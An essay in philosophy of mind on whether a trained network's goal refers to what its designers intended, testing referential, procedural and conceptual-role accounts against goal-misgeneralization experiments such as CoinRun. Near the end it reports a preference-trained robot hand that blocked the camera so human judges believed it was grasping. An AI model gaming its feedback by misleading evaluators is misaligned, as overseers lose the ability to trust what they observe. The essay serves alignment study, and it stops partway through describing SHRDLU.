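# Whether a trained system's goal means what its designers intended: referential, procedural and conceptual-role accounts

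## What a goal in a neural network is, and three accounts of what gives it content

Researchers rewarded a simulated agent for opening boxes in a small world with more boxes than keys. Each box took one key to open. The agent became good at this. When the researchers moved it to a world with more keys than boxes, it kept gathering keys skilfully, though most of them had no box to open.

The natural description of the agent, that it learned the wrong goal (keys, where its designers meant boxes), assumes that something inside the agent worked as a goal and that there is a fact about what it was a goal *of*. Philosophers of mind have argued for decades about what makes an inner state about one thing rather than another. Some say it is the state's causal or functional links with things in the world, some the procedure the system runs, and some the state's place among the system's other beliefs,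 inferences and decisions. These accounts can imply different answers about what a trained network's goal is, and so about whether training gave it the goal its designers had in mind. This matters for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, because a system with the intended goal and a system with a merely similar one can behave alike until conditions change.

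### Training, reward and learned goals

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input is a set of numbers, such as the brightness of pixels or codes for pieces of text. It passes these through layers of simple operations and outputs numbers, which engineers read as, for example, a move in a game or the next word of a sentence. The values that the layers produce for a particular input are the network's activations. A training algorithm sets the weights, usually by starting from random values and adjusting them slightly over many steps to improve a score.

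In training by imitation, the score measures how closely the network's output matches an example. Language models begin this way, by predicting the next word of texts that people wrote. In reinforcement learning, the network acts without an example to copy, a reward function assigns a number to what happened, and the algorithm changes the weights so that actions leading to higher reward become more likely. Engineers often use both on the same network. Either way, the result is a policy, a mapping from what the system observes to what it does.

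The reward function is part of the training set-up. Engineers can switch it off once training ends, and the policy still runs. The reward numbers do not amount to a goal by themselves. According to Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, a reward of 7 means nothing on its own and acquires a meaning only through the preferences among policies that the whole set of rewards expresses. Different numbers can express the same preferences. If a utility function *u* captures how an agent ranks its gambles, so does *au* + *b*, for any positive *a* and any *b*.

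The usual kind of reward function cannot express some aims. Abel and Ho restate a 2021 theorem by Abel and other colleagues: in any finite environment of the standard sort, there is some division of policies into good and bad that no reward function can reproduce if it depends only on the current situation and not on the history. For example, suppose a robot alternates between two rooms whatever it does, and turns left or right in each. Its designers want it to turn the same way in both rooms, but do not mind which way. Let L₁ be the total reward over time from turning left in room 1, and define L₂, R₁ and R₂ likewise. The good policies earn L₁ + L₂ and R₁ + R₂, and the bad ones earn L₁ + R₂ and R₁ + L₂. The two good totals add up to the same amount as the two bad totals, so the good policies cannot both earn more than both bad ones.

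Even if the reward matches the designers' wishes in every training situation, the policy may still learn a different goal. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) describe a policy as planning towards an internally represented goal if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Their clearest example is PlaNet, an agent that learns one model of its current state, another of how actions change that state, and a third of the reward. It tries out sequences of actions inside these models and refines its plan towards those with the highest predicted reward. The reward model is the nearest thing PlaNet has to a goal, and the agent learned it from whatever the rewarded situations had in common. If that model is biased, improving the agent's predictions can make matters worse,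 because the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong goal. Many policies have no separate reward model, and Ngo and colleagues leave open how far these policies plan towards goals represented implicitly in their weights and activations.

As a rule of thumb, Ngo and colleagues expect policies to learn the goals that correlate most consistently with reward. An unintended goal can correlate with reward because the reward is wrong in a consistent way, as when human raters keep rewarding convincing falsehoods. It can also do so because it concerns the feedback mechanism itself, such as the number a supervisor records. Or the correlation may be an accident of the training environment, which seems to be what happened with the keys (researchers call such cases goal misgeneralization). The training algorithm has no access to what the designers meant, and selects for a good score along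 with whatever the algorithm and the network's architecture happen to favour, such as simplicity. Networks may also acquire goals through imitation, without any reward. A network that predicts what people write may do better if it represents the writers' goals, and Ngo and colleagues cite evidence that language models do this.

### Vehicle and content, description and direction

"The network's goal" can mean either the vehicle, which is the physical item that does the representing, or the content, which is what the vehicle is about. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, describes vehicles as physical particulars that bear content and whose causal interactions explain behaviour. The cogs of Babbage's calculating engine are vehicles, and in a neural network the vehicle would typically be a pattern of activations. The content of a goal is the condition under which the goal is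 satisfied.

Machine-learning researchers apply "representation" more loosely, to almost any internal encoding that a model can use. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, accept this usage in engineering. They object when people move from it to claims about what a model represents, because an internal state may correlate with the object in the world, with the light reaching the camera, and with everything that ever triggers the state by mistake. Finding a pattern that activates around keys therefore helps identify the vehicle but doesn't settle its content.

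States also differ in function. A grocery list is directive when it guides a shopper and descriptive when it records what is in the cupboard. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, calls a state descriptive if it carries information about the world and directive if it shapes what the system does. A goal representation is directive, so it is satisfied or unsatisfied, whereas a descriptive representation is true or false. What makes a directive state a representation at all is a further question. A state can also be both descriptive and directive. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-pullyu Representations*, argued that the most primitive representations are both, and the honeybee's dance is a standard example because it reports where nectar is and sends other bees there. The same vehicle can also be descriptive at one time and directive at another. Shea imagines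 a rat in which the same brain cell carries the content *I am at this place* when the senses activate it and *move to this place* when it serves as a target.

Philosophers built most theories of content for descriptive states. Ward complains that the literature has relied on examples such as fly detectors and edge detectors, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content* acknowledge that belief-like states have dominated the discussion. *Directive Content* (Butlin, 2021) also found that directive content had received little explicit attention. So anyone who wants a theory of what goals are about has to adapt one built for descriptive states, which is not trivial. A theory of belief has to make room for error, but a system can fall short of its goal without any error about what the goal is. A chess program, for example, may aim at winning and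 lose every game. A policy's failure to bring something about is therefore weak evidence that it was aiming at something else. The key-gathering agent might have had the goal of opening boxes and a false estimate of how useful a spare key would be.

### One goal on three accounts

Suppose a household robot's neural network has learned by reinforcement to fetch a cup on request. Each request triggers a particular pattern of activation, which steers the robot until a cup is on the table. One day the nearest object that looks like a cup is a shop-window display model made of solid resin, which can't hold liquid. The robot brings it to the table and stops. Has the robot reached its goal?

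On a referential account, the answer depends on how the pattern is connected to things in the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) starts from a crude version, on which a state represents whatever always causes it. On this version a state can never be mistaken, because if a small fox once triggers somebody's "cat" state, the state must have meant *cat or small fox* all along. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Many of them reply by appealing to the state's function, which is roughly what past selection kept it for. Several count learning as a kind of selection, so the reply extends to trained networks. For a directive state, the important connection is from the state to its results. On Shea's version, somewhat simplified, a state has the content *produce C* if its producing C helps explain how the system achieves outcomes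 that evolution, learning or survival has stabilised. Training kept the robot's pattern because it put cups on tables, so the goal concerns cups, and the resin object doesn't satisfy it even if nothing in the robot registers the difference. The weakness of this account is that everything the robot fetched in training was also a cup-shaped object, so the history of rewards fits a goal about cup-shaped objects equally well.

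A procedural account identifies a goal's content with the routine the system runs. Suppes's *Procedural Semantics* (1980) holds that the meaning of a word or phrase is, in finest detail, a procedure or collection of procedures. The paper is about language, but its main example is a command, "Add these numbers". Children learn what it means by assembling routines they already have for looking at a number, remembering it, looking at the next one and adding the two. "Fetch a cup" would break down in the same way into searching, gripping, carrying and a final check, and the goal is whatever passes the check. If the check tests only shape, the resin cup passes and the robot has succeeded. Suppes also allowed looser comparisons, in which two procedures are "result-congruent" if they give the same results for every input in some range, as a program of 500 lines and one of 550 may do. A check for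 shape and a check for holding water are result-congruent in a kitchen that has only ordinary cups.

Proponents of the conceptual-role account suspect that neither links to the world nor isolated tests are enough to give a goal its content. A thermostat responds reliably to temperature, but hardly anyone credits it with a concept of heat, a comparison that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* uses against purely causal theories. According to Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, the view is that a representation's meaning is its role in the agent's perception, thought and decision-making, including the effects it would have had in other circumstances. The robot's pattern is then a goal about cups if it interacts in the right way with the rest of what the robot has learned: that cups hold drinks, that a cracked one leaks, that a mug would do but a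 plate would not. If the robot would put the resin cup back and search again on discovering that the cup cannot hold tea, its goal was still unsatisfied when it stopped. If a robot has none of these connections, "cup" is too rich a description of its goal. Defenders of the account disagree about which connections determine meaning. If all of them do, every new fact the robot learns about cups changes its goal. Defenders can avoid this by counting only some connections, or by requiring meanings to be similar rather than identical, but they have not agreed on one answer, and Block describes the view as more of a framework than a theory.

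The names "procedural" and "conceptual-role" overlap in the literature. Block reports that cognitive scientists sometimes call conceptual-role semantics "procedural semantics", and he includes Woods and Johnson-Laird, who are usually associated with procedures, under conceptual-role semantics. But if two robots use the same shape check and only one connects cups with drinking, they run the same test while the goal has a different role in each. From here on, "procedural" refers to the test or routine, "conceptual-role" to the state's interactions with perception, other concepts, inference and decision, and "role-based" to both accounts together. The conceptual-role account can also overlap with the referential account. Block distinguishes "short-arm" roles, which stop at the sense organs and muscles, from "long-arm" roles, which extend to objects in the world, and a long-arm theorist can accept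 much of what a referential theorist says about causes.

### Intended goals and near neighbours

The intended goal is the outcome the designers wanted the system to pursue, both in training and beyond it. A near neighbour is a goal that agrees with the intended one in the training cases but differs from it in others. "Collect keys" is a near neighbour of "open boxes" as long as keys are scarce, and "bring something cup-shaped" is a near neighbour of "bring a cup" until a cup-shaped piece of resin is on the shelf. Every intended goal has near neighbours because training covers a limited set of cases. Most are too contrived to worry about, but some are worrying because a network could learn them about as easily as the intended goal.

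For any such system, we can ask what its goal is on each account, whether training could have produced the intended goal or at best a similar one, and what evidence we would need to answer those two questions.

Availability means something different on each account. For a referential theorist, the training history helps determine the goal's content, so a few resin cups that earned no reward could change what the robot's goal is about. For a procedural theorist, the intended goal is unavailable unless the system can run some check that distinguishes it from similar goals, and a robot with only a camera may have no way to tell solid resin from a full cup of white paint. On the conceptual-role account, the robot first needs the surrounding knowledge. If it had no grasp of drinking, no schedule of rewards could give it a goal about drinking vessels, however many it fetched.

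Each account needs different evidence: records of what training rewarded, inspection of the check the network runs, or experiments that change one piece of the system's information and test whether its plans change to match. Psychologists already run a version of the last kind on animals. As Abel and Ho describe it, they move the water in a maze, and if a rat with little training stops running to the old spot, they take that as a sign of a goal and not a habit. A similar experiment would help identify the key-gathering agent's goal. If the agent stopped collecting keys once it had information that the spare ones opened nothing, that would be evidence that its goal was boxes. If it kept collecting, keys would be the more likely goal, though a habit or a failure to use the information would produce the same behaviour.

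## The CoinRun agent: what does a learned goal refer to?

The key-gathering agent comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022). The paper's best-known experiment used a video game called CoinRun. The designers wanted the agent to reach a concrete object, a coin, and rewarded it only for that. Referential accounts hold that a goal gets its content from links with things in the world, so this should be an easy case for them.

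### The experiment and its companions

In CoinRun, the agent controls a character that starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Touching the coin ends the level and earns a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. A program generates a large variety of levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorising one route. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, beside a wall, and the agent learned to get there reliably. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random reachable places. The agent still jumped and dodged competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

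An agent that couldn't see coins would still bump into some of them while moving right. To allow for this, Langosco and colleagues measured how often the character would touch an invisible coin. The trained agent touched the visible coin more often than that, so the coin had some influence on it. They also found that putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and doing so in more levels reduced it further.

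The agent was trained with an actor-critic method, in which the actor chooses the moves and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. The training algorithm uses these estimates to judge the actor's choices. Langosco and colleagues compared the estimates on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers traced which parts of the image raised the estimate there, the end wall contributed at least as much as the coin. They then built levels with an end wall that the character could walk through. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin used to be, but the actor continued through the wall all 114 times it got that far. Apparently, the actor had learned to go right and the critic had learned to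 give high estimates at the wall, and neither depended much on coins.

A companion experiment removed position as a clue. An agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line at random places in a maze, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding those where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found reasons to doubt the obvious reading that the agent had learned the colour and not the shape. The agent sees a shrunken image of the maze, and the shrinking erased lines about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. They built a version without this flaw and trained over 1,000 agents. Most still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but when the line was green, many preferred the line.

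The likely reason is that screens make yellow by combining red and green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line by using only the red channel of the image or only the green one, and nothing in the task favors one over the other. Agents that differed only in their random starting weights and the mazes they saw came to rely on different channels. An agent's preference between a green line and a red one accounted for about 56% of the variation in its preference between the yellow gem and the red line, which leaves much of that variation unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well. But for many of these agents, even "yellow thing" was too specific a description of what they had learned to find.

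Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) define this kind of failure in general terms in *Goal Misgeneralization*. It occurs when a model in a new situation is still capable of achieving the intended goal, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. A model is capable of a task if a little tuning would make it do the task well. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as achieving that goal well. They add that the model need not represent a goal internally or want to pursue one.

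The definition that Langosco and colleagues use also concerns behaviour. It compares two explanations of the path τ that a policy takes: that the policy is optimising some reward function *R*, or that it is following some fixed rule *d* with no goal in particular. With η for the prior probability of each *R* or *d*, the two explanations predict the path with probabilities

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R) and p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d).

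A policy has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward and p_agent is the larger. In a small grid world, this calculation gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directedness for a path that led to where the goal used to be, and 7% for a path that got stuck. Both definitions can classify the CoinRun agent as pursuing the wrong goal without settling whether anything inside it is about coins, walls or the right-hand side.

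### How often the coin has to move

Designers would like to know how few out-of-place coins can change the outcome. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a level "distinguishing" if a policy can pursue the near neighbour perfectly there and still do badly by the true goal. Suppose distinguishing levels make up a share α of training, and the score on each level runs from 0 to 1. A policy that pursues the near neighbour everywhere loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α. Real training finds policies that are only approximately optimal, say within ε of the best average score. If α is no larger than ε, the misgeneralising policy falls within that margin, so training could find it. The proof shows only that this can happen, and whether it does depends on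 what the network and the algorithm favour.

Their alternative is to train against an adversary that picks the levels. A policy's regret on a level is the difference between the best achievable score and the score the policy gets. An agent that ignores a moved coin has high regret on levels with moved coins, so an adversary that maximizes regret will keep choosing them. If the policy can observe which level it is in, some policy has zero regret on every level. Any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of zero then has an average score at most ε below the best achievable on any mixture of levels, including the one it meets after training. This guarantee covers only levels the adversary can choose, and it requires a reward function that is correct even in rare cases.

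In practice, the results varied by game. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used three grid worlds: one with cheese that was usually in a corner, one with cheese that was usually on a dish, and one with keys and chests. Ordinary training on a fixed mixture needed about 10% distinguishing levels to succeed in the corner and keys games, but only about 1% in the dish game. In the corner game, all the adversarial methods succeeded with 1%, and some with less. The strongest combination, an adversary that could edit levels and had the exact best score for each, succeeded in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. But when the same adversary had to estimate the best score from experience, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys game, because that experience seldom included a high score on the levels that mattered. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic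 Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) has since proposed an estimate of regret that identifies challenging levels more reliably.

Information that separates two goals can also be present in training but have too little effect. Shah and colleagues rewarded an agent for collecting apples and penalised it when monsters caught it. Shields protected it from monsters but earned no reward themselves. Agents trained on short episodes, in which monsters were almost always around, kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, and so collected fewer apples. Their training had rewarded them for apples and never for shields. But valuing shields for their own sake had reduced their reward very little, because shields were nearly always useful. Agents trained on longer episodes, which included stretches without monsters, did not make this mistake.

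The order of training matters too. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 maze agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, then trained many of them on a second object. They then tested each agent on 276 different pairs of objects. The agents had never had to choose between objects in training, but their choices were fairly coherent. In about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, a single score for each object predicted which one an agent would reach more often. Shape usually counted for more than colour, the reverse of the original maze result. Features of the first goal kept their value after training on the second. When the two goals shared a feature, agents came to value it more and learned less about what was new in the second goal.

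Brown and Young could predict much of this from the training history. In their model, networks treat some features as similar. If there is one training stage and all values start at zero, an object *h* gains value from training on a goal *g* in proportion to M(*h*, *g*) / M(*g*, *g*), where M measures similarity as determined by the network's architecture. A near neighbour is an object with a ratio close to 1. The model has 57 adjustable numbers for all the agents together, whereas each network has 4.8 million weights. The experiments covered only one architecture and one kind of task, and the preference for shape probably comes from the architecture.

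### "Coin", or "coin or end wall"?

Suppose that one pattern of activation in the CoinRun network makes the agent run right, as a goal representation would. The experiments did not isolate such a pattern, but a referential theorist needs something to assign content to, and must then say what the pattern is about.

On the philosopher Fred Dretske's informational account, as summarised in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024), a state carries the information that something is so if, given the state and normal background conditions, the probability that it is so is 1. In the training levels, the coin, the end wall and the far right of the level always occurred together, so any information the pattern carried about one of them it also carried about the other two.

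This is the disjunction problem again, which philosophers usually illustrate with a frog. A signal in the frog's brain makes it snap at both passing flies and small dark pellets flicked past it, so on an account of this kind the signal stands for "fly or pellet". By the same reasoning, the CoinRun pattern stands for "coin or end wall", and the agent that runs past the coin to the wall has reached its goal. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue for researchers who try to read the contents of neural networks, gives a similar example. If a network's "horse" activation also responds to a cow at night, a researcher who relies on correlations will have to label it "horse or cow at night", and will miss the possibility that the network has made a mistake.

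Dretske's remedy was to count only the information that the state carried during the learning period. If a child learns "horse" from horses in daylight, a cow at night can later trigger the state by mistake. This remedy doesn't settle what the CoinRun agent's goal refers to, because the coin and the wall coincided during its learning period.

Dretske also had a more demanding condition, which Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual state correlates with red pellets, and the bird learns to peck when it is in that state partly *because* of the correlation. This condition favours the coin over the wall. The game's code gave a reward for contact with the coin, so the link with coins explains why training preserved the behaviour, while the wall was merely nearby. The network itself had no evidence of this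 difference, but referential theories don't require the content of a state to be apparent from inside the system.

Jerry Fodor tried to solve the disjunction problem without appealing to learning or history. He proposed that a cow can cause a "horse" thought only because horses do. If horses stopped causing such thoughts, cows would stop too, but horses would still cause them if cows stopped. On his account, a thought is about the cause on which its other causes depend, so this one is about horses.

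Fodor's proposal, asymmetric dependence, implies that the CoinRun agent's goal was not the one its designers intended. The agent still runs right when there is no coin, and mostly runs past the coin when it is somewhere else. The proposal concerns what causes a state, so it needs some adaptation for a directive state, but the result is the same: the agent reached coins only because it went right, and it went right whether or not this led to a coin. The permeable wall suggests that the content is something like "go right" rather than "reach the wall". In an agent trained with enough out-of-place coins, the dependence would run the other way, and the content would be about coins. Fodor's proposal therefore follows the agent's present dispositions closely. But it also implies that the original agent succeeded at what it was trying to do, and that the failure was entirely the designers'.

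### What training selected the pattern for

On a function-based theory, the frog can be wrong. If its signal has the function of indicating flies, a pellet sets it off by mistake. But the same history supports several descriptions of the function, and the main theorists choose different ones.

For Millikan, a signal represents the condition under which responding to it did its job. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when it brought in food, so the signal is about food, or flies. For Karen Neander, a signal represents what selection shaped the sensory system to respond to. Goldstein and Levinstein give her example of the toad, whose perceptual states represent small, dark, moving objects because responding to these made toads better at catching flies. On this view, a toad that snaps at a small dark pellet has perceived it correctly, even though the pellet isn't food.

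The three theories differ over the CoinRun agent in the same way. By Millikan's standard, the run to the right did its job only when it ended at a coin, so the pattern is about coins. By Neander's, the pattern is about whatever visual feature the network came to respond to, and the end wall is at least as good a candidate as the coin. Shea's standard is harder to apply. Training stabilised the outcome of touching coins, but the pattern contributed to that outcome by taking the character to the right-hand end. "Reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" both help explain the agent's success in training. The second may explain more, because it accounts for how the agent found coins without paying attention to them.

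All of this assumes that training can confer functions as natural selection does. Butlin argues that it can because, in both processes, something with modifiable features receives inputs from an environment and produces outputs, and feedback on those outputs determines which features persist. These features are traits in a population in the case of evolution, and combinations of weights in a single network in the case of training. A feature's function is then the effect that caused it to persist.

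Butlin distinguishes the functions of parts from the goals of whole systems. An image classifier has parts with functions, but it has no goals, because its answers in training never affect what it sees next. A system has a goal only if its learning is sensitive to how its outputs lead to later rewards. The CoinRun agent meets this condition, since it learned to jump over obstacles to get a reward several seconds later. It still counts as an agent after training ends, because its past explains its behaviour. If engineers trained a second network by imitation to copy its every move, the copy would have no goals of this kind, although nobody could tell the two apart by watching them.

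Other philosophers apply the same reasoning to language models. Goldstein and Levinstein hold that a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in reducing the training error. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that content requires both a causal or informational link with the world and a history of selection or learning that makes some uses of that link correct and others incorrect. They distinguish a model's immediate function, predicting the next word, from functions that human feedback can add, such as producing true statements. The causal link can be indirect. A language model's word "uranium" can refer to uranium through the people who wrote its training text, much as most people's use of the word refers to uranium through other speakers. The CoinRun agent has no such community, so any reference to coins must depend on its own interactions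 with them.

In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) objects that function-based theories became credible by explaining animals without language, which evolution selected for behaviors such as feeding and fleeing. On this objection, the theories lose their explanatory force when systems are selected for producing adequate language. The objection applies less to the CoinRun agent, which is much more like the frog. The agent moves around a simple world and succeeds by reaching a particular object. If training can give a function to any neural network, it should be able to give one to this agent.

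But the case for saying that the agent's goal refers to the coin rests on a very small detail of the training, which is what triggered the reward. A second team could train an agent on the same levels, with the coins still visible, but reward it for reaching the far right instead of for touching the coin. In every training level, the reward would arrive at the same moment as before. If both teams started with the same random numbers, the algorithm would make the same adjustments and produce a network with identical weights. (More generally, any finite training fits many goals.) A theorist who goes by what caused the reward would have to conclude that one network's goal is about coins and the other's is about the end of the level. If the coins were then moved, both agents would run to the end, and the theorist would have to say that the first had failed to reach its goal while the second had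 succeeded.

### What people intended the system to do

Engineers might find it odd to look for a machine's purpose in its training history when they could ask what people built it for. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference paper, develops this thought. A system has the "deployment function" of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if it was trained only to predict words.

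The paper argues that human intentions can give functions to the inner components of a neural network, even though nobody designs those components by hand. A component gets its function from how it contributes to the function of the whole, whether or not anyone knows about it. For example, Roman concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist cracking. The Romans didn't know this, but according to the paper, the minerals still had the function of forming those structures, since this is how they served the builders' purpose. The account allows for malfunction and misrepresentation, as historical accounts do. It is also meant to suit researchers who study networks, who mostly want to know how a component helps or hinders the system in its present use.

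On this proposal, the whole CoinRun agent has the function of collecting coins if people designed it or use it for that. That doesn't imply that the pattern inside it is about coins. The Roman minerals had the function of forming plates, which is more specific than lasting in seawater. Similarly, the pattern contributed to collecting coins by moving the character right. So the intended content may belong to the whole system and not to the internal state that steers it.

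Functions of this kind can also change without any change in the network. If a game designer starts using the same agent to check that levels are passable, running to the end becomes its function. In the experiment itself, Langosco and colleagues trained the agent to collect coins but used it to demonstrate a failure to collect them, and it served that second purpose well. A defender of the theory can reasonably reply that the reward expressed the relevant intention and that the demonstration was a further use of the system, but the theory then needs a rule for deciding which intentions count.

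Another possible standard is what the system itself corrects for. The essay *autonomy as taking responsibility for reference maintenance*, on the online forum LessWrong, points out that an artefact's compensating mechanisms can keep its referent stable, and that the stable referent then determines what counts as an error. This holds even if no designer had that referent in mind. The CoinRun agent compensates for pits and enemies to keep going right, but does little to compensate for having passed a coin, so by this standard too, the content is "go right".

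### Meaning "coin" and running past it

Even if the pattern means "coin", as the designers would hope, because of either the history of rewards or their own intentions, the agent still runs past the coin. Accounts that appeal to functions allow for this, because they are meant to let a state keep its content when things go wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that accuracy is irrelevant to whether a state has a representational function. For example, prey animals may raise false alarms about predators far more often than true ones, because missing a predator is much worse than fleeing needlessly.

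A goal with the intended content therefore does not guarantee the intended behaviour. If somebody proved that a powerful system's goal was about human welfare, and the proof relied on what training had rewarded or what the designers had intended, the system might still do things that were terrible for human welfare, though its state would then be malfunctioning. The minimax-regret guarantee, by contrast, is only about behaviour and would hold whatever the network's states were about. In CoinRun, training could apparently have produced the intended behaviour if coins had been out of place in just a few per cent of levels. On a function-based account like Millikan's, those extra levels would have made the agent better at achieving its goal without changing the goal's content, whereas on Fodor's account they would have changed the goal.

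A sceptic may conclude that once we know what the policy does in every situation, we learn nothing more by labelling the content of its goal as the coin or the end of the level. The two teams with identical networks illustrate this most clearly, since their agents behave identically despite having different content labels. Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization without appealing to any internal goal. A reader's comment on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* makes a similar point about objects that are usually either blue, furry and egg-shaped or red, smooth and cubic. Once we have checked all the features of an odd one, we learn nothing more by asking which kind it belongs to. The commenter would call a "horse" activation mistaken only if it led to bad predictions, for example about what a torch would reveal, and thinks that past optimisation is irrelevant.

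*Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose* adds an argument against basing functions on history. A heart that came together by chance in a swamp would still pump, and one speaker argues that denying that pumping is its function misses why we care about functions. A chance copy of the CoinRun network would likewise run to the right just as well as the original, and anyone about to switch it on would want to know this, whatever its origins. Butlin, however, accepts that a perfect replica of an adult human that emerged from a swamp would not immediately be an agent.

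It is also possible to find a misgeneralised policy without any theory of content. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a method that learns a policy in the form of a decision tree, a readable series of yes-or-no tests. The training environment always had the goal in the top right corner and a patch of lava in the same place. Anyone who inspected the tree could see that the agent had not learned the actual task, and when the goal or the lava moved, it got stuck. (By the definition of Shah and colleagues, getting stuck looks more like a failure of capability than a misgeneralised goal.)

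The sceptic is right about a frozen network whose complete behaviour we already know, but we hardly ever know that. The CoinRun policy is a large neural network, not a readable tree, and nobody can list its response to every possible image. People have to guess how it will behave in new situations, and a description of its goal is a compact way to do so. "Go right" and "go to the wall" fitted the original tests equally well, but they implied different behaviour when the character could walk through the wall, and the experiment showed which description fitted. Brown and Young's object scores were useful in the same way, because they predicted choices that had not been used to calculate them.

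This reply defends only the labels that predicted behaviour. Those labels describe what the agent currently steers towards, and Fodor's account comes closer to them than Millikan's does. A defender of historical content can rightly say that "coin" supplies the standard by which the agent fails, which no description of the policy can do by itself. But the sceptic can get the same standard from the designers' instructions without locating it inside the network.

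The better defence of the historical label is that knowing the first agent's goal has the function of getting coins helps us predict how further training will change the agent. If the two teams keep training their identical networks, each with its own reward, and a few coins appear in odd places, the first team's agent will lose reward whenever it runs past one. The second team's agent will not, so the two networks will start to differ. The sceptic can reply that the label really gives us information about the reward function. I accept this reply for a network as simple as this one, where "coin" appears in the game's code and in the designers' plans but plays little role in the agent.

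A content claim can also separate a mistaken goal from a mistaken belief, as with the key-gathering agent. If the CoinRun agent had the goal of reaching coins but wrongly expected them to be at the end of every level, it should have changed course when it recognised one elsewhere. It mostly kept running with the coin in plain view, and the critic's estimates hardly responded to coins. This counts against the false-belief explanation, though not decisively, since the network may have failed to recognise a coin in an unfamiliar place.

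## A robot hand that only looked as if it was grasping: the goal as a test

The reward in CoinRun came from the game's code, which registered contact with a coin. For many tasks nobody can write such code, so the reward has to come from people who watch the system and judge it. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used such judgements to train simulated robots, including one that was supposed to grasp objects. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), it instead put its hand between the camera and the object, which made it look to the people judging the video as if it was grasping the object. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate.

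A procedural account seems to fit this case well. If a goal's content is the test the system applies, then the hand reached its goal by passing its test, and the fault was in the test. But the training involved more than one test, and at least one was outside the robot.

### How the judgements became a reward

The method comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. It uses two kinds of neural network. The policy chooses the robot's movements, and a reward model estimates how much a person would like them. Three processes run side by side:

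1. The policy acts, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The system shows a person pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long. The person picks the better clip, calls them equal, or declines to compare them.
3. Another algorithm adjusts the reward model to fit all the comparisons so far.

To fit the reward model, the algorithm adds up the predicted rewards over each clip. If the totals are *R*₁ and *R*₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

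exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂)).

If two clips have equal total reward, the predicted chance that the person prefers either one is 50%. If one clip's total is higher by 2, the predicted chance that the person prefers it is about 88%. The comparisons determine only the differences between rewards, so adding 5 to the reward for every moment would not change the predictions for clips of equal length. Christiano and colleagues therefore normalized the rewards to average zero. They also allowed for a 10% chance that the person answers at random, and they trained several reward models and asked about the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most.

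The method needed little human effort. With 700 comparisons, each taking a few seconds, it nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight standard robotics tasks. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, while the policy gathered about 70 hours of experience. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for backflips by hand, but it produced a less elegant flip.

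People can easily judge a backflip from a video, but a grasp is harder because it depends on contact between the fingers and the object, which a flat image may not show. The method also relies on the reward model to extend people's judgements to the behaviour nobody watches, which is the large majority.

### "Pick up the red block"

Computer programs of the early 1970s strongly influenced the idea that meanings are procedures. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Solving the problem of meaning*, NASA approached the computer scientist William Woods in 1970 because geologists wanted to use its data on moon rocks but would have had to learn the database's own language. Woods built a system that translated English questions into procedures for searching the data. To find the average amount of aluminium in a certain type of rock, such a system goes through the samples, tests whether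 each is of that type, and averages the aluminium figures for those that are. Woods turned the approach into a general account of meaning in *Procedural semantics as a theory of meaning* (1981).

Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, which he wrote at MIT at about the same time, did this with commands. It controlled a simulated arm in a simulated world of coloured blocks. Somewhat simplified, it handled "pick up the red block" like this:

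1. It worked out the grammar of the sentence: a verb, "pick up", and an object, "the red block".
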